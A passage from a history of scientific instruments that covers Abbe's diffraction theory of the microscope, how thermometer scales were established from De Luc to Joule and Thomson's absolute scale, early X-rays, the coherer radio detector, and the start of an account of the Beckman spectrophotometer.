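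Early makers therefore covered the outer part of the lens, as Galileo had done with his objective. A small opening, or stop, behind the lens cut off the worst rays and made the image look cleaner. But light spreads when it passes through a small opening, an effect called diffraction. Hermann Helmholtz described an easy way to see it in *On the Limits of the Optical Capacity of the Microscope* (1874). If someone looks through a pinhole in a card at the Sun's reflection on a thermometer bulb, the bright point becomes a disc with light and dark rings around it, and the disc gets larger as the hole gets smaller.

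A microscope with a small stop shows every fine speck in the specimen as a round disc, whose size depends on the stop and hardly at all on the speck. Muscle, nerve and skin would all appear to consist of little balls of one size. Poor lighting made the image worse. Helmholtz noted that the outlines of dark objects become useless when a microscope's flame-lit illuminator sends only a narrow cone of rays through the specimen.

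Milne-Edwards could reasonably have taken the globules' uniform size as a sign that he had found a universal building block, but an artefact of the lens would have produced the same uniformity. Changing the stop would have helped to separate the two explanations, because it alters the size of diffraction discs but not of real globules.

Joseph Jackson Lister, a London wine merchant who worked on lenses in his spare time, designed a better microscope, which the instrument maker James Smith built in 1826. Lister used it with Thomas Hodgkin, a physician at Guy's Hospital, to look at blood and a range of tissues. In *Notice of some microscopic observations of the blood and animal tissues* (1827), they described the red blood cells as discs hollowed on both sides. They saw no nucleus in these cells, and they found fibres in muscle where Milne-Edwards had reported globules. The differences they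 saw between tissues supported their observations, because a fault in the lens should have affected every specimen alike.

Bracegirdle examined the surviving microscope 150 years later and found almost no chromatic or spherical aberration. He tried stops of several widths and found that the one left in the instrument was the widest that did not spoil the image. He photographed muscle and blood through the same lens, and the pictures showed the muscle's stripes and blood cells without a nucleus. His slides were modern and stained, so they had more contrast than anything Hodgkin and Lister saw. The lens is weak, and he thinks the instrument once had a stronger objective that is now lost.

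The evidence for the explanation of the globules is less direct, because it comes from how uncorrected lenses generally behave and not from a test of the instrument Milne-Edwards used. In *Reconstructing the History of the Globule Hypothesis*, Wilk attributes the optical explanation to some historians and sets out to re-examine it. Milne-Edwards modified his conclusions soon after 1823.

Colour-corrected lenses were still unreliable because spherical aberration blurred the image. In 1824 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel reported that the newest colour-corrected microscopes were no better than the old ones at magnifications above 200. Lister published the remedy for spherical aberration in 1830. A corrected lens has two positions at which this aberration is smallest, and if the maker places a second lens so that its own best position coincides with one of these, the pair magnifies more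 without reintroducing the blur. By 1840 good microscopes were on sale in England and abroad.

### Ranking lenses by what they could show

Buyers now needed a way to compare one maker's lens with another's. They usually tried each lens on a test object, a specimen with very fine regular markings. Friedrich Nobert, a German instrument maker, sold glass plates on which he had ruled groups of parallel lines with a diamond, each group finer than the last. A lens that separated the lines of a finer group ranked higher. Like Galileo's two paper circles, the plates required no theory of the instrument. Nobert's ruling machine also fixed the spacing of the lines, so the correct spacing was known independently of any microscope.

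Microscopists also tested lenses on butterfly scales and on the patterned silica shells of diatoms, which are single-celled algae. They judged a lens by whether it showed the markings. Diatoms were cheap, and some species have markings as fine as any that Nobert could rule. But microscopists knew what the markings looked like only from the best lenses. *Pleurosigma angulatum*, a favourite test, showed two or three sets of crossing lines in some lights and a field of hexagons in others, and observers disagreed about whether its shell had ridges, bumps or pits. Microscopists could therefore use diatoms to rank lenses, but not to check whether the best lens gave a true picture.

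### Why better-corrected lenses showed less

Ernst Abbe, a physicist at the University of Jena, worked with the instrument maker Carl Zeiss on microscopes designed by calculation. He published the resulting theory in 1873 in *Beiträge zur Theorie des Mikroskops und der mikroskopischen Wahrnehmung* ("Contributions to the Theory of the Microscope and of Microscopic Perception"). Abbe reports that Zeiss's staff measured the optical properties of every piece of glass, then made each curve, thickness and opening to calculated dimensions. In the stronger lenses, they left a single distance adjustable to correct for small manufacturing errors.

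According to MacTutor, an online archive of mathematicians' biographies, Abbe's pupil Siegfried Czapski recalled that the first new lenses gave disappointing images, duller and less detailed than those from the old lenses. Under the accepted theory, the new lenses should have given better images, because they brought the rays from each point of the specimen back together far more exactly. The old lenses were badly corrected but took in a wider cone of light.

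Abbe compared lenses of many focal lengths and apertures on butterfly scales, diatoms, muscle fibres and lines that he had ruled himself. The width of the cone of light that a lens admitted made no difference to the outlines of things larger than about a hundredth of a millimetre. For anything finer, lenses that admitted a wider cone always performed better, however strongly the detail was marked.

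Abbe showed that slanting light brought out fine lines because of its angle to the axis of the microscope, and not by casting shadows, as many microscopists thought. Slanting light helped just as much with lines in a film of silver far too thin to cast a shadow. And when he tilted the specimen and left the light parallel to the axis, the lines stayed invisible, even though the light struck the surface at a slant.

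According to Abbe, everyone had applied the theory of telescopes and cameras to the microscope, assuming that it gathers the rays from each point of the object into a matching point of the image. He argued that images of fine structure do not form this way.

### From diffraction to a limit

Abbe's explanation is easiest to follow for a grating, a set of parallel lines at an equal distance d from one another. Light of wavelength λ that shines straight through it leaves in several separate beams. One beam goes straight on. The others go off at the angles θ at which light from neighbouring gaps is in step, which happens when the difference in path is a whole number m of wavelengths:

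d sin θ = mλ.

The straight beam has m = 0, and the beams on either side, with m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are the diffracted orders. The finer the grating, the more widely they spread. Abbe showed that anyone can see them by focusing on a finely lined specimen, taking out the eyepiece and looking down the tube. The image of the lamp or mirror appears with a row of coloured copies on each side, each blue on the edge nearer the middle and red on the outer edge.

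The lens collects only the beams that leave the specimen within some angle α of its axis. These beams interfere where they meet in the image, adding in some places and cancelling in others, which produces the pattern of light and dark lines. A single beam has nothing to interfere with and gives an even patch of light, so the lens must collect at least two neighbouring beams to show the grating with its true spacing.

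If the light comes straight up the axis, the first order enters the lens only when λ/d is no greater than sin α, so the smallest visible spacing is λ/sin α. Slanting light does better. The straight beam can enter at one edge of the lens while the first order enters at the opposite edge. The angle available on each side is then α, and the condition becomes

d (sin α + sin α) = λ, or d = λ/(2 sin α).

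This is why slanting light helped in Abbe's trials. If a liquid with refractive index n fills the space between specimen and lens, the wavelength there shrinks to λ/n. The limit becomes

d = λ/(2n sin α) = λ/(2NA),

where NA, the numerical aperture, stands for n sin α. Green light has a wavelength of about 550 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). With a numerical aperture of 1.4, as in a good modern lens used with oil, the smallest spacing is 550/(2 × 1.4), or about 196 nanometres.

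Abbe stated the rule in words. He thought no lens could go much beyond a numerical aperture of 1, the maximum possible in air, so he put the ultimate limit of resolution at about half a wavelength of blue light. Later oil-immersion lenses resolved finer detail than that, but the rule still holds for them.

Abbe listed the spacings of the markings on the usual test objects, and the formula gives the aperture a lens needs to resolve them in slanting green light.

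| Test object | Spacing (micrometres) | Numerical aperture needed |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly scale (*Hipparchia janira*), long stripes | 2 | 0.14 |
| The same scale, cross stripes | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| *Pleurosigma angulatum* (diatom) | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| *Surirella gemma* (diatom) | 0.3 | 0.92 |
| *Frustulia saxonica* (diatom) | 0.25 | 1.10 |

The formula also helps explain the globules reported in the 1820s. Bracegirdle measured a numerical aperture of 0.16 for Lister's surviving lens, so the lens could separate lines about 1.7 micrometres apart, roughly half the width of a supposed globule. A stop that cut the aperture to 0.08 would have raised the limit to about 3.4 micrometres, almost exactly the width that Milne-Edwards reported, and nobody could have seen the true structure of a globule-sized region through a lens stopped down that far.

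Helmholtz arrived at the same limit independently. He began with the microscope's opening instead of the specimen, and calculated when the fringes around each point of light become wide enough to hide a fine grid. For a lens in air and light of 550 nanometres, he obtained a limit of 275 nanometres. His paper supplied the mathematical proofs that Abbe had left out of the 1873 essay.

### Lines that were not in the specimen

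Abbe tested his explanation by placing small screens just above the objective, where the diffraction orders are separate, and blocking some of them while he watched the image. For the decisive trials he used weak lenses and specimens whose structure he already knew, such as lines ruled in glass between 0.03 and 0.002 millimetres apart. Microscopists had no such independent knowledge of the structure of diatoms.

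When Abbe let through only the straight beam, outlines stayed sharp but fine detail disappeared. A grating with 100 lines to the millimetre looked like a uniform surface at any magnification, and two neighbouring lines merged into one broad line with crisp edges. A single diffracted beam gave a bright shape on a dark ground, with no detail inside it. When he let through two or more beams, lines appeared, and they differed depending on which beams he had let through.

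The most striking case was a grating seen by the straight beam and the second orders, with the first orders blocked. It showed twice as many lines as it really had. The equation for the orders explains why. The second order leaves at the angle given by

sin θ = 2λ/d = λ/(d/2),

which is the angle of the first order from a grating with half the spacing. The lens receives beams in the same directions as it would from that finer grating, and it forms an image with the finer grating's spacing. Lines 2 micrometres apart look as though they were 1 micrometre apart. Abbe put the false image next to the image of a grating that really was twice as fine, in the same field of view, and could not tell them apart.

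Abbe also laid two gratings across each other. When they crossed at right angles, he could make diagonal lines appear that neither grating contained. When they crossed at 60 degrees, a third set of lines appeared, as strong as the two real ones, and the three sets formed sharp hexagons like those on *Pleurosigma*.

These artefacts would have passed microscopists' usual checks. They were sharp, came into focus at the same setting as the true image, and reappeared with every combination of objective and eyepiece under the same lighting. Agreement between the instruments was not independent confirmation, because they were all losing the same beams. The Jesuits' agreement about Saturn's companions had the same weakness.

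An ordinary microscope has no screens above the objective, but the edge of the lens also blocks diffracted light. When the markings on a specimen are only a few wavelengths apart or less, most of the diffracted light misses even a very wide lens. In normal use, strong lenses with the mirror in certain positions showed fine lines between the coarse stripes of a butterfly scale, and Abbe explained these lines as the same kind of doubling he had produced on purpose. Others could repeat the experiments cheaply. According to *Pioneers in Optics*, Abbe proposed a demonstration kit in 1876, and Zeiss manufactured it for many years. Buyers could get a stop with three slits that passed only the straight beam and the second orders.

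### Which images to believe

Abbe divided what a microscopist sees into two parts. Things that are large compared with the wavelength, or that stand alone, such as a single thread or granule, have outlines that resemble the object. Patterns of fine, closely packed detail do not have to resemble it at all. They are signs that some regular structure is present, and the most anyone can infer is a structure that would send out the observed beams. (Later optics treats both as one process, in which the lens catches nearly all the light that matters for a coarse object and little of it for a fine one.)

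Abbe applied his theory to the diatom *Pleurosigma*. Its markings send out six diffracted beams around the straight one, at about 65 degrees for blue light, and no lens could catch any others. Seven beams in that arrangement must produce hexagons. Anything in the shell that repeats in a pattern of equilateral triangles 0.48 micrometres high would send out the same beams, whether bumps, pits or patches of denser material. No light microscope, however perfect its lenses, could therefore settle microscopists' arguments about the shape of the markings. Electron microscopes later could, because they use far shorter wavelengths.

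Abbe gave the same warning about striped muscle. He thought that differences in lighting and aperture explained part of anatomists' long disagreement over the stripes. His theory doesn't cast doubt on Hodgkin and Lister's main finding, because the outline of a separate fibre many wavelengths wide is reliable. The stripes across the fibre show that it has some repeating structure, but not what that structure is.

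The theory set a limit on the detail a microscope could show and gave a reason to doubt some reports. Test objects could not have done either, because they ranked lenses by the finest detail anyone had seen so far, and the next lens might always show more. In 1853 two observers had counted 5,120 lines to the millimetre on the diatom *Navicula arcus*, a spacing of 195 nanometres. Helmholtz pointed out that this was far below the limit for objects in air, and he did not trust the count. He was readier to accept a photograph of *Surirella gemma* with up to 4,000 lines to the millimetre. That spacing was also slightly below the limit for green light, but photographic plates respond mainly to blue light, which has a shorter wavelength. He also discussed a proposal by the physicist Johann Listing for magnifications of up to 50,000. At that magnification, lines at the limit of 275 nanometres would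 look about 14 millimetres apart, with no further detail between them.

Abbe's theory also exposed a weakness in the tests used to compare lenses. When a lens only just separates the lines of a test object in slanting light, the two beams that form the image pass through opposite edges of the lens and nothing passes through the middle. A maker could therefore correct only the rim and still win the comparison. In ordinary work the light crosses many parts of the lens at once, and if these parts do not agree, details at one level in the specimen seem to sit above it or shift sideways. Abbe suspected that this fault caused many disputes about complicated structures.

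He proposed a different test with the same diatom. The observer takes a broken piece of *Pleurosigma* with a clean edge, lights it at a slant, and checks whether the edge and the pattern come into focus together and in the right place. He claimed that a lens that passes in the middle of the field will give correct images of any specimen in any light. He used "correct" to mean that the lens properly combines all the light it collects. Even a lens that passes will show the wrong number of lines if it doesn't receive the beams needed for the right number.

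## The thermometer before a theory of heat, 1740s to 1854

Microscopists could test a lens on Nobert's ruled plates because his machine fixed the spacing of the lines independently of any lens. Thermometer makers had no such independent standard. A person can tell warm water from cool by touch, but not whether the step from 40 to 50 degrees equals the step from 50 to 60. Makers usually marked the level of the liquid in melting ice and in boiling water, and divided the distance between the marks into equal parts. The result is a true scale of temperature only if the liquid expands by the same amount for each degree.

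Different liquids do not expand in proportion to each other, so two thermometers can give the same reading at both calibration marks and different readings in between. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, was convinced that mercury was better than alcohol and compared the two at length, according to *Difficulties and Refinements*, a chapter in a history of the thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang compares three liquids in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU lecture notes of the same title reproduce his figures. The three thermometers give the same readings at 0 and 100 °C but different readings in baths at temperatures in between.

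| Liquid in the thermometer | Cool bath | Warm bath | Hot bath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 25 °C | 50 °C | 75 °C |
| Alcohol | 22 °C | 44 °C | 70 °C |
| Water | 5 °C | 26 °C | 57 °C |

At least two of these liquids must expand unevenly. Chang calls the difficulty of finding out which ones the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws). It has four steps:

1. Someone wants to measure a quantity X, here temperature, that nobody can observe directly.
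2. They infer X from a quantity Y that they can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y).
4. To test the law they need values of both X and Y, but they have no values of X without the law.

A physicist could avoid the circularity by defining temperature as the reading of a mercury thermometer. Mercury would then expand evenly by definition, but so would alcohol if an alcohol thermometer were used for the definition. People who thought of temperature as a real property, with one true value in each bath of water, still had to find out which liquid gave readings closest to that value.

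Even the two marks were hard to fix. Granados Mateo (2026) relates in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that in 1776 the best thermometers disagreed by several degrees Fahrenheit about where water boils, and the Royal Society appointed a committee to address the problem. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled, explosively. Steam at standard atmospheric pressure turned out to be a steadier reference than boiling water. Experimenters could discover this even with a thermometer whose degrees were uneven, because they only had to see whether its liquid returned to the same mark. That check could not show whether the degrees between the two marks were even.

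### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc tried to make water of known temperature between the marks by mixing hot and cold water. In a book of 1772 he reported the results on a scale that runs from 0 at freezing to 80 at boiling. Suppose someone mixes equal masses m of water at 0 and at 80 degrees, and no heat escapes. The heat that the hot water loses equals the heat that the cold water gains, so the final temperature T satisfies

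m c (80 − T) = m c (T − 0), which gives T = 40.

Here c is the specific heat of water, the heat needed to warm a unit of mass by one degree. A thermometer whose liquid expands evenly should read 40 in the mixture, the calculated temperature. De Luc's mercury thermometer read 38.6, his olive oil one 37.8, his alcohol one 33.7 and his water one 19.2. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

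The calculation works because c cancels, which it does only if water has the same specific heat when it warms from 0 to 40 as when it cools from 80 to 40. If the average specific heat is c₁ below the final temperature and c₂ above it, the balance becomes

c₁T = c₂(80 − T).

Suppose that mercury was right and the mixture really stood at 38.6. Then c₁/c₂ = 41.4/38.6, or about 1.07, so water would need only 7 per cent more heat per degree in the lower range than in the upper one. For alcohol to be right, water would need 37 per cent more. De Luc's figures alone could not exclude either possibility. He could not measure water's specific heat at different temperatures, because that requires a thermometer already known to have equal degrees.

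De Luc's critics, most of whom thought of heat as a fluid called caloric, had theories in which the specific heat of water varied with temperature. John Dalton argued in 1808 that hot and cold water shrink slightly when they mix, that the shrinkage reduces their capacity for caloric, and that the mixture must therefore be hotter than De Luc calculated. If so, every liquid on De Luc's list was further from the truth than he thought. René-Just Haüy had argued in 1803 that more of the caloric goes into expanding the water at low temperatures, and that the mixture must therefore be cooler than De Luc calculated, in which case mercury might be exactly right. Modern measurements show that water's specific heat varies by only about 1 per cent between freezing and boiling, so De Luc's assumption was a good one, but his critics were right that he had not established it.

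Caloric theorists mostly favoured air as the thermometric substance. In 1802 Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac each found that different gases expand by the same fraction when heated through the same interval, which suggested that something simple governs them. Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a proof in 1821. He took temperature to be the density of free caloric in space, and argued that the pressure P and temperature T of a gas depend on its density ρ and on the free caloric q in each molecule:

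P = K₁ρ²q² and T = K₂ρq², so P = (K₁/K₂)ρT.

At constant pressure, the density then falls as the temperature rises, and the volume grows in exact proportion to T. But nobody could measure q or check the forces between caloric particles from which Laplace derived the two equations. As Chang observes, even if the volume of a gas depends only on its temperature, it does not have to increase by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature.

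### Regnault's comparisons

Henri Victor Regnault avoided theories of caloric. The French government had commissioned him to measure the physical quantities that matter for steam engines, and he published the first results in 1847. His test could rule out a thermometer without anyone knowing the true temperature. It required thermometers of one type to agree at all points, not only at the marks where the maker had set them, which he called comparability. Chang traces this requirement to what he calls the principle of single value, that a real property cannot have two different values at once. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath read 354 and 360.5, at least one of them is wrong.

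Regnault compared mercury thermometers made of four kinds of glass. The NYU notes give their readings, which all agreed at 100 °C but diverged at higher temperatures.

| Air thermometer | 150 °C | 200 °C | 250 °C | 300 °C | 350 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |
| Mercury in ordinary glass | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
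| Mercury in green glass | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
| Mercury in Swedish glass | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |

The glass tube of a mercury thermometer expands as well as the mercury, and different glasses expand by different amounts. Between the freezing and boiling points of water, mercury grows by about 1.8 per cent in volume and ordinary glass by about 0.25 per cent, so the glass noticeably affects the reading. Air grows by about 37 per cent, some twenty times as much as mercury, so differences between glasses affect an air thermometer about twenty times less.

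Mercury thermometers made of ordinary glass agreed with the air thermometer to within about 0.3 degrees up to 250 degrees, so a defender of mercury could have proposed using only that glass. But anyone who compared the two only up to 250 and then trusted the mercury thermometer at higher temperatures would have been 4 degrees off at 350. Choosing ordinary glass also required already trusting the air thermometer, since the mercury readings alone gave no reason to prefer it.

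Regnault varied the density of the air in his air thermometers. He kept the air in each at a nearly constant volume and measured its pressure, which at 0 °C was 763 millimetres of mercury in one instrument and 583 in the other. At the highest temperature he tried, the pressure had risen to 2.225 times its starting value in the first and 2.224 times in the second, and the thermometers read 339.68 and 339.39 °C. This gap of 0.29 degrees was the largest in the series.

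Some gases did not behave like air. A thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide agreed with the air thermometer at 97.56 °C but read almost 3 degrees lower when the air thermometer read 320.68 °C. Regnault decided to use only the air thermometer above 100 °C.

Regnault's apparatus contained mercury thermometers, the type he was rejecting, to measure the temperature of the air in the thin tubes outside the bulb. According to NYU, Chang allows this because the tubes held little air and stayed at low temperatures, where mercury thermometers agree well, so any error was small. Chang also notes that Regnault judged the air thermometers by whether their final readings agreed, and a serious fault in the corrections for this air could have made them disagree.

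Regnault's comparability test could rule out a type of thermometer, but it could not show that a remaining type was correct. If every air thermometer were relabelled so that a reading of t became t²/100, the marks at 0 and 100 would stay where they are, while 50 would become 25. Any two thermometers that agreed before would still agree, so the new scale would pass the test, although its degrees would differ greatly in size from the old ones. Chang also points out that the test need not leave exactly one type. Two types might each be consistent but disagree with each other, or every type might fail. Regnault was fortunate that his results favoured air so clearly. He could defend the choice with fewer assumptions than De Luc, but he had not shown that air expands evenly.

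### An absolute scale

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, went to Paris in 1845 to work in Regnault's laboratory. According to the encyclopedia biography *Thomson, Sir William (Baron Kelvin of Largs)*, he first read an account of Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines there. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), Thomson praised the agreement between Regnault's air thermometers but called their scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". The scale depended on the choice of a particular gas at a particular pressure.

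Carnot's theory offered a way to define temperature without relying on a particular substance. Carnot had argued in 1824 that the most work a given amount of heat can produce in passing from a hot body to a cold one depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on steam or air. Thomson therefore proposed a scale on which a unit of heat descending through one degree would yield the same work at any temperature. On an air thermometer's scale, a one-degree descent yields less work at high temperatures than at low ones. Thomson's scale had no lowest point, because −273 °C on an air thermometer lay infinitely far down it.

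This definition assumed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, as water passes over a mill wheel. In 1848 Thomson thought turning heat into work was probably impossible, although he mentioned in a footnote that James Joule disagreed. Joule's experiments on friction had suggested that work and heat convert into each other at a fixed rate. Thomson built on Joule's measurements in his later work on the dynamical theory of heat and needed a new definition of temperature.

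Joule and Thomson (1854), in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion*, supplied one. They considered a perfectly reversible engine, one that can run backwards without loss, which takes in heat Q₁ at one temperature and gives out heat Q₂ at another. The temperatures are in the ratio of the heats:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

Joule and Thomson kept a difference of 100 degrees between melting ice and steam, and put melting ice at about 273.7 degrees above absolute zero. On this scale, an ideal engine that takes in 373.7 units of heat at the temperature of steam would release 273.7 units at the temperature of melting ice and turn the other 100 into work.

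Nobody could build such an engine. Joule and Thomson instead forced air through a porous plug and measured how much it cooled. An ideal gas, whose pressure multiplied by its volume is proportional to absolute temperature, would not cool. Air at 17 °C cooled by about 0.26 degrees for each atmosphere of pressure it lost. From this cooling and Regnault's measurements of how air expands and compresses, they calculated the error of his standard air thermometer. The error stayed under a twentieth of a degree between 0 and 100 °C. At 300 °C the thermometer read about 0.4 degrees too low.

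Regnault's pressure readings alone could not have established absolute temperature. Joule and Thomson noted that even a complete record of a gas's pressure in every state would give no information about it. The temperatures in such a record could still be relabelled, as on the t²/100 scale. The cooling at the plug ruled out this relabelling because the laws of heat and work relate the cooling to absolute temperature.

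Scientists could now correct the readings of older thermometers in two steps. When a mercury thermometer of Choisy-le-Roi crystal reads 305.72, Regnault's table gives 300 on the air thermometer. Joule and Thomson's correction raises this to about 300.4 on the absolute scale, counted from melting ice. Joule's figure for the work equivalent of heat had been a reason for redefining temperature, and later physicists similarly used better thermometers to correct the readings behind it. Joule compared one of his thermometers with one used by Henry Rowland, who then converted Joule's figure to the scale of his own air thermometer. The physicist Arthur Schuster thought some doubt remained and returned to the question in *On the Scale-Value of the late Dr. Joule's Thermometers* (1895).

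### Standards that correct themselves

The plug experiment seems to bring back the circularity, because Joule and Thomson measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers. For one calculation they also assumed that air expands uniformly from 0 to 100 °C, which was true by definition on the air thermometer's scale. The circularity did little harm because the thermometers only had to measure a small effect. If their degrees were 1 per cent too large, the measured cooling would be about 1 per cent wrong, and a 1 per cent error in a correction of 0.4 degrees is only 0.004 degrees.

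Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from an inherited standard, without proof that it is right, and use it to make measurements that later correct it. Regnault used mercury thermometers to help build air thermometers that exposed the faults of mercury, and Joule and Thomson used data from his air thermometers to correct the air thermometer itself. Granados Mateo stresses that on this account the justification comes afterwards, from the success of the corrections.

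The freezing point of mercury is another of Chang's examples. Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury keeps contracting regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later compared an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces an electric current when heated or cooled. All of them put the freezing point near −40 °C, about a degree from the modern value. These instruments rely on different properties of different materials, so their agreement was better evidence than agreement among alcohol thermometers alone would have been.

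One objection is that instruments can agree with each other and all be wrong. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them, and his critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. In a passage quoted by NYU, Chang judges that these rival standards were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their "main strength was in their agreement with each other". The timing method relied on a law of cooling that nobody had proved for such temperatures, and nobody had a conclusive argument for air thermometers before Regnault.

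Regnault's air thermometers shared an error. His two instruments differed by 0.22 degrees at about 281 °C and by 0.29 at about 340 °C, yet by Joule and Thomson's calculation the standard one already read 0.4 degrees low at 300 °C. The calculated error shrinks with the density of the air, so the thermometer with thinner air should have read about 0.3 degrees low there. The 0.1-degree difference might have alerted him to the error, but it was smaller than the scatter in his readings. From 1847 to 1854, users of the air thermometer had good reason to prefer it to the mercury thermometer, but they could not tell how far its readings were from the true temperature.

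Joule and Thomson's figure for melting ice has the same weakness. Two of their calculations gave 273.68 and 273.72 degrees, and they thought the result uncertain by two or three tenths of a degree. The modern value is about 273.2, so both figures were roughly half a degree too high. The two figures agreed closely partly because both relied on Regnault's data on how the pressure of air rises with temperature. A third calculation, which used William Rankine's formula for the pressure of air, gave about 272.8.

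## Laboratory apparatus as black boxes, 1895 to the 1980s

Joule and Thomson could correct the air thermometer because they had a theory of heat and work. Over the next century, scientists came to depend on many instruments that they could not have corrected in this way. Some used an effect that nobody could yet explain. Others used well-understood physics, but manufacturers sold them in closed cases, and buyers no longer had to learn the physics.

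### X-rays, 1895 to 1912

In late December 1895 the German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen reported that a nearly empty glass tube with a high voltage across it gives off invisible rays, which pass through flesh and darken a photographic plate. Within months doctors in Europe and North America were using the rays to examine fractures and find bullets. Röntgen called them X-rays because he did not know what they were. He could not bend them with a prism or a magnet, and he guessed that they were lengthwise vibrations of the ether, the medium then thought to carry light. Other physicists proposed that they were very short light waves or irregular pulses, and from 1907 William Henry Bragg argued that they were neutral particles.

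The decisive experiments came in 1912, when Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping, following a suggestion by Max von Laue, sent X-rays through a crystal and photographed a pattern of separate spots. The grating equation, d sin θ = mλ, shows why nobody had managed this with a ruled grating. X-rays have a wavelength of about 0.1 nanometres, so lines a micrometre apart would turn them by only six thousandths of a degree. Atoms in a crystal lie roughly 0.3 nanometres apart, which gives an angle of nearly 20 degrees. (The exact rule for a crystal is different, but the angles are of this size.)

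Doctors did not need to know the wavelength of X-rays to use them. Röntgen had already found in his laboratory that the rays travel in straight lines and that thick or dense objects stop more of them, which is enough to predict a shadow. Doctors could also check the images against other evidence. They knew from anatomy what the bones of a hand look like, and a surgeon who cut where the plate showed a needle could see whether it was there.

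None of these checks tested what the rays did to the body. A tube could make excellent pictures while harming its operator, so good pictures did not show that it was safe. Many operators judged a tube by holding a hand in front of it and looking at the shadow on a fluorescent screen, and some developed burns and later cancer. Clarence Dally, who worked on X-rays for Thomas Edison, died of his injuries in 1904.

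### The coherer

In 1890 the French physicist Édouard Branly put loose metal filings between two electrodes in a tube. Their resistance was many millions of ohms, but when he made an electric spark some distance away, it fell to a few ohms and stayed there until he tapped the tube. According to Falcon and Castaing's *Electrical conductivity in granular media and Branly's coherer*, David Hughes had noticed a similar effect in 1879 but failed to convince the Royal Society. Oliver Lodge in Liverpool made the tube more dependable, added a mechanism to tap it and named it the coherer because the filings seemed to stick together. Guglielmo Marconi used one in 1895 to receive radio signals from 2.4 kilometres away, and by 1899 he was sending messages across the English Channel (Guarnieri, *A Question of Coherence*, 2016).

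Marconi improved the coherer through his choice of materials and dimensions. Fleming (1903), in *Hertzian Wave Wireless Telegraphy*, describes the result as a glass tube about an eighth of an inch wide, with most of the air pumped out. It held a mixture of 95 per cent nickel and 5 per cent silver filings in a gap of one to three millimetres between two silver plugs. The ends of the plugs were slanted, so an operator could change the sensitivity by turning the tube to move the filings to a wider or narrower part of the gap.

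Physicists disagreed about why the resistance fell. Lodge first thought that the voltage from the radio wave welded the grains together, and he and others also suggested that the grains attracted each other electrically and formed chains. Branly set the particles in wax or resin so that they could not move, and the resistance still fell. It also fell in a column of six steel balls or discs, each a few centimetres across. He concluded that the insulating material between the grains must be important. Karl Guthe and Augustus Trowbridge's measurements on a row of metal balls led to the proposal that electrolysis took place in films of water on the metal.

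Even the basic measurements conflicted. Fleming reports that Carl Kinsley found a critical voltage at which each tube suddenly began to conduct, averaging 2.2, 3.8 and 5.5 volts for three tubes. William Eccles tapped his tubes continuously while raising the voltage and found no sudden change. Kinsley's tube with the lowest critical voltage was the most sensitive telegraph receiver, and Eccles could relate the shape of his smooth curves to how well his tubes received signals. Both men could rank coherers, much as microscope buyers had ranked lenses, while disagreeing about what happened inside them.

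Telegraphers could easily test a coherer because the sender knew what message had gone out. Coherers also respond to lightning, which could cause false signals. Alexander Popov used one in 1895 to detect lightning 30 kilometres away. But lightning would not produce a readable message in Morse code, so receiving one was strong evidence of a transmitter.

Accounts of the coherer's reliability differ. Fleming wrote that Marconi had made it as certain and simple in operation as an ordinary telegraph relay, but Fleming had designed Marconi's transmitting station in Cornwall and was hardly neutral. *Coherer*, Taylor's guide to the Marconi collection at Oxford's science museum, calls Marconi's version better than earlier ones but still "insensitive and unreliable". Marconi judged even a more sensitive mercury coherer inadequate for commercial work across the Atlantic. He began replacing the coherer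 with a magnetic detector in 1902, and vacuum tubes later replaced that.

Engineers thus stopped using the coherer before anyone had explained it. Vandembroucq and colleagues (1997), in *Breakdown patterns in Branly's coheror*, still described its behaviour as not completely understood. Falcon and Castaing later passed a current through a chain of stainless steel beads, each 8 millimetres wide. As they raised the current, the voltage levelled off at about 0.4 volts for each contact, and the resistance afterwards stayed low. The temperature T at a small metal contact depends on the voltage U across it:

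T² = T₀² + U²/4L,

where T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings and L is a constant, 2.45 × 10⁻⁸ volts squared per kelvin squared. With U = 0.4 volts and T₀ = 290 kelvin, T comes to about 1,310 kelvin, or more than 1,000 °C. That is hot enough to soften or melt tiny points of contact, so the beads weld together.

Lodge's first guess therefore looks right. Fleming doubted that heat simply welded the filings, partly because they cohered at voltages far too low to make a spark, but the bead experiment suggests that welding needs no spark. That experiment passed a direct current through a row of steel beads, however, so it is weaker evidence of how radio waves acted on Marconi's filings.

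### The Beckman spectrophotometer

By the 1930s chemists knew that vitamin A strongly absorbs ultraviolet light at about 325 nanometres, so they could work out how much a food contained by measuring how much of this light an extract absorbed. Ganguli describes the equipment of the time as cumbersome and expensive in *The First Commercial UV-Vis Spectrometer*. With a photographic instrument, an analyst had to line up a lamp, a slit and a prism, photograph the light that came through the sample and through plain solvent, and develop the plates. She then measured how dark each plate was and converted this into light intensity, which required knowing how that type of plate responded to ultraviolet light.

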